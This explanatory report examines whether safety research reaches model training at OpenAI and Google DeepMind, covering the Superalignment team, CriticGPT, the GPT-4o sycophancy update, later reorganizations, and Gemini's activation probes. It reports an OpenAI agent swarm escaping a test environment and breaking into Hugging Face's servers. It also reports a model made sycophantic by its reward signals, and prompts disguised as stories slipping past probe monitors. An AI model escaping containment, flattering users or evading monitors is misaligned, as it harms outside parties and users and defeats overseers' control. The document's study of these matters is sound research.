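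That is a good reason to use the critic, and OpenAI announced on June 27, 2024, that it was "beginning the work to integrate CriticGPT-like models into our RLHF labeling pipeline". (RLHF is RL from human feedback.) This would be the third level of use, in which a method helps make labels. The announcement describes only the beginning of that work, so it doesn't establish that any released model was trained on ratings made with a critic's help.

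McAleese and colleagues also didn't test whether better reviews lead to a better model. The ideal experiment, they wrote, would train one model on ratings from contractors who had a critic and another on ratings from contractors who didn't, then compare the code the two models write. They skipped it because it was expensive, and assumed that catching more bugs would improve the final model. They acknowledged that this assumption might be wrong, because a critic can introduce its own errors, and if those errors are consistent, they may make RL work worse. Anyone deciding whether to put critics into the ChatGPT pipeline would want to see the results of that experiment first.

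Both projects had more contact with ChatGPT's training than the team's mandate suggests. The weak-to-strong paper used ChatGPT's preference data. CriticGPT's contractors came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, almost all of its inputs came from OpenAI's RLHF pipeline, and it started from the same checkpoint as the ChatGPT models in the experiments. McAleese and coauthors thank several colleagues for a "tremendous post-training stack" and Barret Zoph, then the head of post-training, for support near the end. Acknowledgments are usually polite, but it's hard to see how the project could have happened if the post-training team had been hostile to it.

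### The fight over compute

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation on May 17. In a thread on X, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute.

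Four days later, Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), published in Fortune, gave a more detailed account based on about half a dozen anonymous sources. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the sources said that Superalignment's budget never came close to 20% of what the company had secured by July 2023. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but executives routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. One source said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

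Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how you read it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing in its first ten months and still kept its word. The refused requests are better evidence that the team was a low priority, because OpenAI was turning down work it had publicly called critical while the team was far below any version of the 20%. Chips were in demand across the company, so it would help to know how often other teams' flex requests failed. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment.

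The sources disagreed about when the compute shortages began. One said they had been there from the beginning. Five said they got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work. The sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute.

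Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike in a joint post. They wrote that OpenAI had to keep raising the level of its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model", and called for "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean more testing of the models OpenAI was then developing and less work on making future ones safe. If he was right, Altman and Brockman disagreed with Leike about what kind of safety research was worth doing, as well as how much to fund.

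OpenAI told the roughly 25 people still on the team that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them. Publicly, it said it had moved them into its broader research arm. Several AI safety experts told The Information that separating the team from other researchers might have been a mistake from the start, in part because separation can create an "us-versus-them dynamic".

More people left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, estimated in August that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to about 16 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). His count includes people outside the Superalignment team. He described the departures as people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated protest. He also said there was a "chilling effect" on publishing research about AGI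 risks. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record.

The team's weak-to-strong paper had 12 authors, and at least five of them had left by the end of August: Sutskever, Leike, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. Kokotajlo said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, so the research may have continued after the team ended.

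### Schulman takes over

OpenAI gave Leike's responsibilities to John Schulman, the cofounder who led post-training. Gizmodo, citing Wired, reported that Schulman would lead research on the risks of more powerful models. Schulman was therefore responsible for both research on aligning future models and post-training current ones. This combined role should have helped if ownership of the training recipe had been the main obstacle.

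The arrangement lasted less than three months, because Schulman left for Anthropic in early August. About six weeks after he took over, OpenAI announced that it was starting to bring critics into its labeling pipeline, which fits the idea that putting both jobs under one leader speeds up adoption. But by then the CriticGPT researchers had been collecting data on the ordinary ChatGPT pipeline for several months, and Schulman had given them detailed feedback on the manuscript, so OpenAI would probably have brought critics into the labeling pipeline anyway.

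Schulman left to focus on alignment and hands-on work, but he wrote that he wasn't leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research. He said OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area", according to Telecomlive's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman leaves Sam Altman company for rival Anthropic*. His account contradicts that of Leike, who by then also worked at Anthropic.

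Neither man was a neutral witness. Leike had just lost a long argument with the company. Schulman was a cofounder leaving on good terms, and people rarely criticize an employer in a farewell note. He had also run the team that trained the main product, which probably had less trouble getting chips than Leike's did. Within six months of joining Anthropic, Schulman was leaving for a startup founded by Murati, two sources told Fortune (2025).

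### What failed

None of these accounts describes a post-training team rejecting a finished method. Leike and Fortune's sources complained about compute and priorities. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" said that its training method wasn't ready, and OpenAI said it was starting to adopt CriticGPT. Some refusals may have gone unreported, because former employees risked losing their equity if they criticized the company. But Fortune's sources described refused compute requests and named the executives responsible, so they would probably have mentioned a rejected method if they had known of one.

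The Superalignment team's history fits the ownership theory better if separation does its damage before a method is finished. It gives little support to the simple version, in which researchers finish a method and the owners of the recipe turn it down. A research team with no product has to ask executives for chips that product teams also want, and this team had nobody with the standing to win that argument once the one leader who could was gone. A team that can't get compute also can't run large experiments, so its methods stay immature and the owners of the recipe never have to reject them.

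CriticGPT is the best candidate for a project limited by a refused compute request. The researchers did not test whether critics improve the final model because of the expense, and they trained their reward model on only as much ChatGPT data "as the compute budget allowed". Neither detail proves that a refused request was to blame, and the full test would also have needed a lot of paid human labeling.

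More compute might have helped less with weak-to-strong training. Burns and colleagues designed their setup to need little compute, and they list among its advantages that it works with any pair of models and needs no human labelers. They didn't know why the method worked so much better on language benchmarks than on ChatGPT's preference data. More compute would have let them try more ideas, but the main obstacle was that nobody understood the problem well enough.

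It is also unclear whether merging the teams earlier would have solved the compute problem. CriticGPT might have received its compute-heavy final test, since it was expected to improve ChatGPT's training data within months. But a manager trying to ship a release could easily have cut the weak-to-strong research.

The team also had very little time. OpenAI gave it four years but closed it after ten months. Even RL from human feedback had taken more than four years to reach the product.

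## How OpenAI moved its safety teams into model development, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024. Over the next two years it moved other groups that worked on safety or model behavior closer to the people who train its models. If the division between teams keeps safety methods out of training, these moves should have helped. It's hard to tell whether they did. Only one of them clearly put researchers under the head of post-training. The change to the reward signals that OpenAI has described in most detail made ChatGPT worse, and it came months before those researchers moved.

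### The flattering GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

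For each big update, OpenAI's staff test many small changes to training separately, then combine the promising ones into one model. During RL, OpenAI scores that model's answers using several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

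To take an invented example, a user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can give a blunt answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the blunt answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, so training on that signal alone favors bluntness. The thumbs signal scores them 0.3 and 0.9. If it gets 30% of the weight, the blunt answer totals 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65 and the flattering one 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69. Training now favors flattery, although the primary scores haven't changed. In this example, the switch happens once the thumbs signal has more than a quarter of the weight.

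OpenAI didn't give the real weights, and it didn't blame the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal alone. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

The finished model then did well on automated tests of behavior, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination, but mainly to track progress. Experienced staff tried the model by hand, in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some said its behavior felt slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's account uses "we" throughout, so it isn't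 clear who overruled the testers or which team they belonged to.

OpenAI also admitted that its ongoing research on mirroring and emotional reliance hadn't become part of its deployment process. It had no deployment test for sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for a while and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, discourages it. This is decent evidence of a gap between research and production. But what OpenAI lacked was an evaluation, which is only the second level of use, and it didn't say whether team boundaries caused the gap or nobody had treated the problem as urgent.

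Meanwhile, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training recipe. ChatGPT's users supply these ratings for free, and a trial with real users is well suited to showing the benefits of training on them. An oversight method that made answers more accurate but less pleasant could do badly in the same trial, even if the post-training team proposed it.

OpenAI moved quickly once the problem was obvious. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation) late on Sunday, April 27, and the next day began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. By May 2 it was adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process. It also promised to treat deception, hallucination and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgment and the user trials looked good. In its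 first post on the episode, it said it would refine its core training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy. OpenAI made all these commitments about three months before it moved any behavior researchers into post-training, so its response looks a lot like Google DeepMind's history with jailbreaks, where the lab acted once the problem began to cause damage.

### Model Behavior joins Post Training

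In the first reorganization, in August 2025, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the Model Behavior team would join the larger Post Training team, according to TechBriefly's summary of a TechCrunch report. Its roughly 14 researchers now reported to Max Schwarzer, the Post Training lead. Chen explained that a model's personality had become a critical part of developing it. Joanne Jang, the Model Behavior team's founding leader, left the team to start OAI Labs, a group inside OpenAI that would invent new interfaces for working with AI. She reported directly to Chen.

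The transfer of the Model Behavior team is the clearest example of integration at OpenAI, because it put the researchers under the person who ran post-training. The team had contributed to every OpenAI model since GPT-4 and worked on sycophancy, political bias and what the models should say about AI consciousness. Because it was already supplying part of the training recipe, or at least shaping it, the transfer can't show what happens to researchers whose methods had never influenced training.

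The most visible improvement also came too early for the merger to explain it. OpenAI said that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than its predecessors, and Model Behavior had worked on GPT-5 as a separate team. The team therefore seems to have helped fix a serious behavioral problem without formal control over the training recipe. Users objected to part of the result, complaining that the new model was cold. OpenAI gave them back access to GPT-4o and released an update to make GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", which it said did not increase sycophancy.

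The work was still part of post-training in 2026. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* posting for a Personality and Model Behavior team lists the job under post-training and describes putting the team's research into ChatGPT. *Researcher, Agent Post-Training, Personality* places a similar role in the group that trains the company's agents. The researchers, or their successors, can therefore get their work directly into products.

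In the Personality and Model Behavior posting, OpenAI expresses particular interest in how individual users want ChatGPT to behave and in models that feel tailored to each of them. There's nothing wrong with that, but giving people the personality they want is uncomfortably close to the incentive behind the April 2025 failure. The posting is also some evidence for the worry that safety-minded researchers who join a product team will end up working on the product team's problems.

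### Mission Alignment was not the alignment team

In February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had broken up a seven-person group and transferred its members to other teams. Joshua Achiam, who had led the group since its creation in September 2024, became "chief futurist". The group was not OpenAI's alignment research team, although some reports described it that way, so its closure matters less here.

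*OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026), published in TechCrunch, called the mission alignment team the company's internal unit for alignment work. To explain what the team did, the article quoted the alignment research team's blog and one of that research team's job postings. The Next Web later called the mission alignment team the successor to Superalignment.

OpenAI's own description is quite different. The speaker biography in its *Event Replay* (October 2025) describes Achiam's job as helping the organization with "defining and evangelizing the mission". At the event, the host thanked the team for working with philanthropists, holding a meeting with university faculty and involving members of the OpenAI Forum, a community of outside experts. Some of those experts had evaluated OpenAI's models, so the team may have had some contact with testing. Sam Altman's original announcement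 also fits this description, since Weights & Biases' *More leadership changes at OpenAI* summarized it as saying that Achiam would keep the company's culture and operations in line with its mission.

Achiam also told the audience that he often heard from "the safety teams" that they wished they could run more experiments. People don't usually talk about their own team like that. (The remark is interesting for another reason. Seventeen months after Jan Leike complained that Superalignment was struggling for compute, safety researchers at OpenAI were apparently still short of it. Achiam said that everyone else was too.)

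TechCrunch may have corrected its story. The website Ftrain quotes a version with a different opening, which describes the team's purpose as communicating the company's mission to the public and employees. OpenAI also still had a head of alignment, Mia Glaese, that July, which would be strange if it had abolished its alignment team five months earlier. But her title isn't evidence of how many researchers she had or what they were working on.

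A spokesperson told Ropek that the closure was a routine reorganization and that the former members were doing similar work elsewhere in the company. Critics can still reasonably object to closing a group that existed to keep the company to its mission. But the group wasn't developing training methods, so its closure is no evidence about whether such methods reach production.

### The July 2026 merger

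The largest change came in July 2026. Maxwell Zeff reported in Wired that Chen had told staff OpenAI's safety teams would report to Glaese, whose title changed from vice president of research to vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, told colleagues the same week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of Safety Systems, reporting to Glaese.

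In the memo, Chen justified the merger by saying that safety work was harder than ever to coordinate because OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and release cycles had become much shorter. In a statement to Wired, Chen also said safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

This more modest version of the ownership theory is fairly plausible. Suppose that handing a safety dataset from one team to another takes three weeks. That is about a ninth of a six-month release cycle but half of a six-week one. A boundary between the teams that was only annoying in 2024 could therefore have become a serious obstacle by 2026, even if both teams wanted the same thing.

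But the reporting lines in the memo don't establish who controls the recipe. Zeff doesn't say whether the post-training team also reports to Glaese. If it doesn't, Chen or the managers on both sides would still have to settle a dispute between a safety researcher and the owner of the recipe. The change may also have been less new than it sounded, since The Next Web counted it as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

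Heidecke, Jain and Glaese had already co-written the paper on deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI used to train its reasoning models in 2024. They didn't need the 2026 reporting lines to get that method into production. Perhaps they would have needed them for a method that was more expensive or less obviously useful, but nobody has given an example of one that OpenAI's earlier structure was blocking.

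Zeff's report gives no reason for Heidecke's departure. He may have disagreed with the merger, which had just put his former organization under someone else, but many other leaders were leaving around the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had also led safety teams, along with several business executives. One of its sources called the executive departures an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. Axios also cited a Wired report that the reorganization of the teams handling alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models was messy. The merger probably didn't improve coordination that summer, whatever its long-run effect.

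The timing was also bad because OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 in the same week as the memo and said the model showed concerning kinds of misaligned behavior compared with earlier ones. Later that month, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task.

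### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to study catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. In a statement for that year's UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI said the team would do the research and monitoring behind a new Preparedness Framework, alongside the existing work of Safety Systems. In this report's terms, it was mainly an evaluation team.

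Its authority was always limited. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a committee called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice. At about that time, OpenAI told the publication Obsolete that it had put all governance of this work under the committee, which Agarwal chaired. The first sign of the change was the team head's move to other work, which Obsolete reported in *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. So the people who measured the risks had lost some formal responsibility more than a year before the 2026 dispute.

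In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the team's work among senior staff on existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The Financial Times hadn't withdrawn its report when The Next Web added the denial on August 18.

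The two accounts overlap a lot. OpenAI said that separate research leaders, all reporting to Jain, were responsible for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement. The Financial Times had also described responsibilities divided by subject. Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, was now working on what happens if AI systems start to improve themselves. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether several leaders with one boss are still a team. That matters if nobody below Jain is responsible for weighing all the risks together, but the disagreement is narrower than the headlines suggested.

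The framework survived. In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's hacking ability, and on September 1 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model, Astra, was the first to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if the company has no plans to release it. The people who write an evaluation can therefore delay training without controlling any part of the training recipe. The delay gives others time to align the model better or build protections around it, but doesn't improve the model's alignment by itself.

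In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" in handling sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni said they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, and Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

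The researchers had also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research and two other organizations. The pilot could eventually help outsiders see how safety research affects training, depending on what the assessors are allowed to examine and publish.

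### Did integration change how OpenAI trains its models?

Neither Zeff's report on the July memo nor The Next Web's names a training method that OpenAI adopted, or planned to adopt, because of the merger. Both describe managers, schedules and a role in decisions. The omission is some evidence that OpenAI didn't have finished oversight methods going unused for lack of a receptive manager, though memos about reporting lines don't usually discuss reward functions.

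*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), published ten days after Wired's story, describes the best candidate for a change in training. OpenAI had allowed limited internal use of a model trained to work on hard problems for a long time. The model's persistence helped it solve them but also gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then used what it had learned to build new evaluations and improve the model's alignment on long tasks.

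Improving alignment presumably involved some change to post-training. But much of this work probably began before the merger, because OpenAI had to notice the failures, pause access, design tests and make the improvements before it could write about them. The immediate cause was also a model misbehaving in front of its own employees, who could see the problem and had a strong reason to fix it, as OpenAI did with GPT-3's failure to follow instructions and GPT-4o's flattery.

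Later documents emphasize catching bad behavior as well as training it away. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists model alignment alongside sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. For models used inside the company, OpenAI plans to test their alignment and watch them closely. Tests and monitors are at the second level of use, and they may be the right priority for OpenAI, since its agents have just broken into someone else's servers. They are also easier to add than a new reward signal, because they don't risk making the model worse at something else.

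Even a clear change in training after July would be difficult to attribute to the merger, because the new reporting lines, a model with worse misalignment and a public hacking incident all came that month. Under the ownership theory, the new reporting lines would lead OpenAI to adopt more safety methods. Under the "no present need" explanation, the model's misalignment and the hacking incident would have the same effect. Five months is also a short time, even with OpenAI's faster releases.

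A convincing case that the merger changed training would involve an older method. Suppose OpenAI's alignment researchers had published a debate technique in 2025, the post-training team had left it out of several models, and a system card from late 2026 then listed it as part of training. If the technique hadn't become more effective or less expensive to run, and if it addressed something other than that summer's failures, the merger would be the most likely explanation. A new penalty for agents that break out of test environments would be much weaker evidence, since OpenAI would have wanted one however its teams were organized.

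## Google DeepMind's AGI safety team and the Gemini teams

OpenAI kept changing who its safety researchers reported to, but at Google DeepMind the bigger change was in what the alignment researchers chose to work on. They used to avoid urgent work on the current Gemini models, but by July 2026 they were trying to get their research into those models. They have also written openly about methods that disappointed them, which helps balance the four successes at OpenAI.

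### The three groups

The AGI Safety and Alignment Team, led by Rohin Shah, works on severe risks from advanced AI. It is mostly an alignment research team, although its Frontier Safety staff also test models for dangerous capabilities. In a hiring post from February 2025, Google DeepMind traced its AGI safety work to a team that existed by 2016. In August 2024, Shah's team had between 30 and 50 people, depending on who counts as a member.

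Gemini Safety is a safety-training team. Google DeepMind's job ad *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety (AI)* describes post-training the company's latest models, making them more robust to attack and designing evaluations of their behavior. Google advertised a more senior role in June 2026, *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*. The new hire will design and ship SFT and RL recipes that make Gemini safer, and will "own the path from research to production", which includes working with Shah's team to bring alignment research into practical training. Google also wants someone who can influence stakeholders and "resolve incentives", so it apparently expects the job to involve some bargaining.

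The third group, Gemini post-training, is responsible for the whole training recipe. Shah told 80,000 Hours that by December 2025 one of its leaders was Anca Dragan, previously the head of safety. Shah still reported to her. In 2024 Dragan had led the organization that contained both Shah's team and Gemini Safety, so she knew the alignment research before she had a say over the recipe.

Google DeepMind had a form of integration by late 2025, since its head of alignment research worked for a co-leader of post-training. A similar arrangement at OpenAI, under John Schulman, lasted less than three months.

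Shah's role is advisory. If he thinks a model is unsafe to launch, he tells Dragan, and if she agrees, she can recommend against the launch to the people above her. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can overrule them both. When a listener asked whether the team had a veto, Shah objected to the question because it treated the team and the company as adversaries. He sees his job as giving decision makers the right information.

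### How the team changed its policy

In August 2024 the team's main bets were amplified oversight, testing for dangerous capabilities, and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model. Shah and Farquhar later explained that the team had avoided working on Gemini's current priorities because those priorities took a lot of effort and seemed to be poor analogies for future risks. In 2024 one of the team's researchers guessed that working only on present-day safety would make the team's research about ten times slower. He still thought some of that work was worth doing, partly because the team would eventually have to put its research into practice and would benefit from the experience.

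This history doesn't fit the simple version of the ownership theory well. The researchers didn't have finished methods ready for the post-training team to adopt, and many of them had decided, for fairly sensible reasons, to work on something else.

In the February 2025 hiring post, Shah wrote that he used to think the team should do whatever seemed most important. He now preferred projects that used the lab's special advantages, such as access to the best models, or that Google DeepMind would clearly want to integrate into its practice "at some point". Researchers still picked their own projects, as long as they could convince Shah that the work might matter and could find enough collaborators.

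Shah also wrote that none of the team's projects was short of compute. He guessed that a small percentage increase in staff would help about ten times as much as the same percentage increase in compute. A year earlier, OpenAI's Superalignment team had complained that it was short of compute. If Shah was right, a lack of compute can't explain why his team's oversight methods hadn't reached Gemini.

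The larger change came in the July 2026 update, in which Shah and Farquhar wrote that the team was "now fully in the midgame" and was focusing more on getting things into production. A new group called Deep Alignment looks for projects likely to carry over to future AI systems, then works closely with the Gemini teams to put them into practice.

They gave several reasons. Models now seem similar enough to the systems that could greatly speed up AI research, so progress on one should often transfer to the other. Some properties may also persist from one generation of models to the next, so a mistake in today's training could be hard to undo. And if Gemini models start driving AI research soon, those are the models that need to be aligned.

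The researchers came into closer contact with the Gemini teams because they changed their minds about which work was useful. None of the reasons above is about reporting lines. Dragan's move to post-training may have made the contact easier, but Shah and Farquhar didn't mention it.

The change is also incomplete. In their hiring post from the same month, Farquhar and Shah still listed a focus on much more capable future systems among the things that set the team apart, and they still expected much of the work on current systems not to generalize. They did expect the team to put a growing share of its effort into implementation, mainly through Deep Alignment and control. Control means limiting the damage an AI system could do even if it were misaligned, for example by monitoring it. The team has already helped Google's security staff add monitors to the AI agents the company uses internally.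 It hasn't named a Deep Alignment project that changed how Google trained a released Gemini model.

### A hundred constraints and one set of weights

Shah explained most fully why safety work is hard to get into Gemini in an interview with Wiblin recorded on December 4, 2025. He said Google has to produce a single set of weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it on a single serving system. That model has to follow instructions, behave safely, respond quickly, speak many languages and satisfy perhaps a hundred such constraints. A change meant to improve one can unexpectedly damage others.

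Suppose, for illustration, that a new safety dataset has a 1% chance of damaging each of the hundred properties, and that these chances are independent. The chance that it damages none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. So nearly two times in three, somebody has to find the damage and either repair it or drop the dataset. Real side effects aren't independent, but small risks still add up across many properties.

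Because a lab can make only a few safety changes at a time, Shah advised outsiders to treat it as apathetic, even though he thinks the people there do care. Someone who wants a change should explain exactly what the lab needs to do and why it won't conflict with the other constraints, because everyone is busy. When a problem appears after release, the lab mostly uses filters outside the model, since the weights are the hardest part to change.

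Shah said that the team had plenty of ideas and that implementing them was harder than coming up with them. It therefore needed software engineers and "people who just want to do the obvious thing and land it" more than it had a year or two earlier.

His advice to outside researchers follows from the same picture:

- Ask someone at a lab whether the work would be useful before spending months on it. Shah said surprisingly few people do this.
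- Work on a problem that the lab already cares about, and offer a solution, a metric or an evaluation. A paper that merely improves understanding is unlikely to be used soon.
- Measure the side effects. A dataset that improves one safety score is much more persuasive if its inventor has checked the three other scores it was most likely to harm.
- Try the simplest method first, and try hard to make it work. Academics have an incentive to publish something fancier, and it can look better than it is because they spent less time tuning the simple alternative.

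Shah's example of the most useful outside research was the work on AI control from Redwood Research, a nonprofit. Google DeepMind had always planned to monitor its models, but Redwood supplied a way to test how well monitoring works, including a distinction between models the lab trusts and models it doesn't. Redwood's researchers did not work at the company, which makes a team's position inside a lab look less important. However, a framework for evaluating monitors is easier to adopt from outside than a new training method.

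I find Shah's account plausible as a description of the bottleneck, but it doesn't fully replace the ownership theory.

If constraints limit each release to a few safety changes, the people responsible for the training recipe have the most say in which ones are included.

### Activation probes reached production

The team's clearest success in production is the activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state. As Gemini processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer. A probe learns to detect information in these activations about what the prompt means, including whether the user seems to be asking for help with a cyberattack.

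The simplest version is a linear probe. If xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, taken from a middle layer, the probe multiplies it by a learned list of weights w and averages over the n tokens in the prompt:

score = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

If the score is above a threshold, the system treats the prompt as harmful. Gemini computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Using a second language model to check every prompt could double the cost of the service.

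Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. Averaging scores across tokens can cause this. Suppose harmless tokens score −1 and ten tokens in a request for an attack score +5 each. In a 20-token prompt the average is +2, and the probe catches the request. In a 1,000-token prompt the average is −0.94, and the probe misses it.

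Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but can cause false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has many chances to contain one suspicious-looking token. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues prefer to average the scores over every run of ten neighboring tokens, weighting the tokens that seem most relevant more heavily, and then take the highest average. In the example, this gives about +5 for both prompts.

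Their tests on cyberattack prompts show the tradeoff. The last column covers attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as innocent-looking stories.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe (weighted average) | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, highest score | 0.0% | 44.0% | 3.9% |
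| Ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the checker | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

When the researchers set the probes' thresholds, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because blocking ordinary programmers would badly damage a coding product. This is an example of one of Shah's constraints. Even a probe that catches every long attack is unusable if it also flags 44% of harmless long prompts.

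Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. For deployment, the researchers recommend using a probe to decide the clear cases and sending the uncertain ones to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and made fewer errors, although the margins of error were wide. However, Kramár and colleagues wrote that their techniques don't much reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defense.

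Google has deployed probes informed by this research in the public versions of Gemini. Shah and Farquhar called them "quite a complex change in production" because they affect so many parts of the software. Presumably, the serving system has to pass activations to the probe, and another component has to act on the result. The probes closely resemble the kind of method that Shah described as hard to adopt, one that reads the model's internals and also changes the software around it.

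The probes still reached production. Shah and Farquhar credit the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy for severe AI risks, which led the company to start developing defenses well before it needed them. The danger was also concrete, and the probes took little compute to run. Under these conditions, an alignment research team can evidently get a demanding method into production even though other teams own the systems involved.

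However, the probes don't alter Gemini's weights. They are used for monitoring, the second level of use, so the team didn't need to get anything added to the training recipe. The case shows that organizational complexity can be overcome, but it gives much less evidence about whether the owners of the recipe would accept a new reward signal.

### Sparse autoencoders didn't beat a simpler method

In August 2024 the team's interpretability research centered on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are meant to break a model's activations into understandable pieces. An SAE approximates a vector of activations x as b + Σ aᵢdᵢ, where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a learned direction and aᵢ is how strongly that direction is present. Training pushes most of the aᵢ to zero, so only a few pieces are active at once. Researchers hope that each piece corresponds to a concept, such as "legal language" or "the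 user is angry".

Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so it is hard to check whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead tested whether SAEs were useful for a practical task. They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2, one of Google's smaller open models, and tested the detectors on different datasets and on jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous question contains.

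An ordinary linear probe did almost perfectly, even on the new jailbreaks. SAEs had seemed to have an advantage because a detector that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. But a detector using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. One using about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

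The SAEs did help the researchers notice flaws in their data, such as a difference in how often harmful and harmless prompts ended in brackets. Simpler tools may also reveal such flaws, since *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results with them.

Smith and colleagues said that their own result wasn't enough to justify a change of direction, but several other groups had found similar problems. The team moved most of its effort away from SAEs, though in December 2025 it released *Gemma Scope 2*, a new collection of SAEs for outside researchers.

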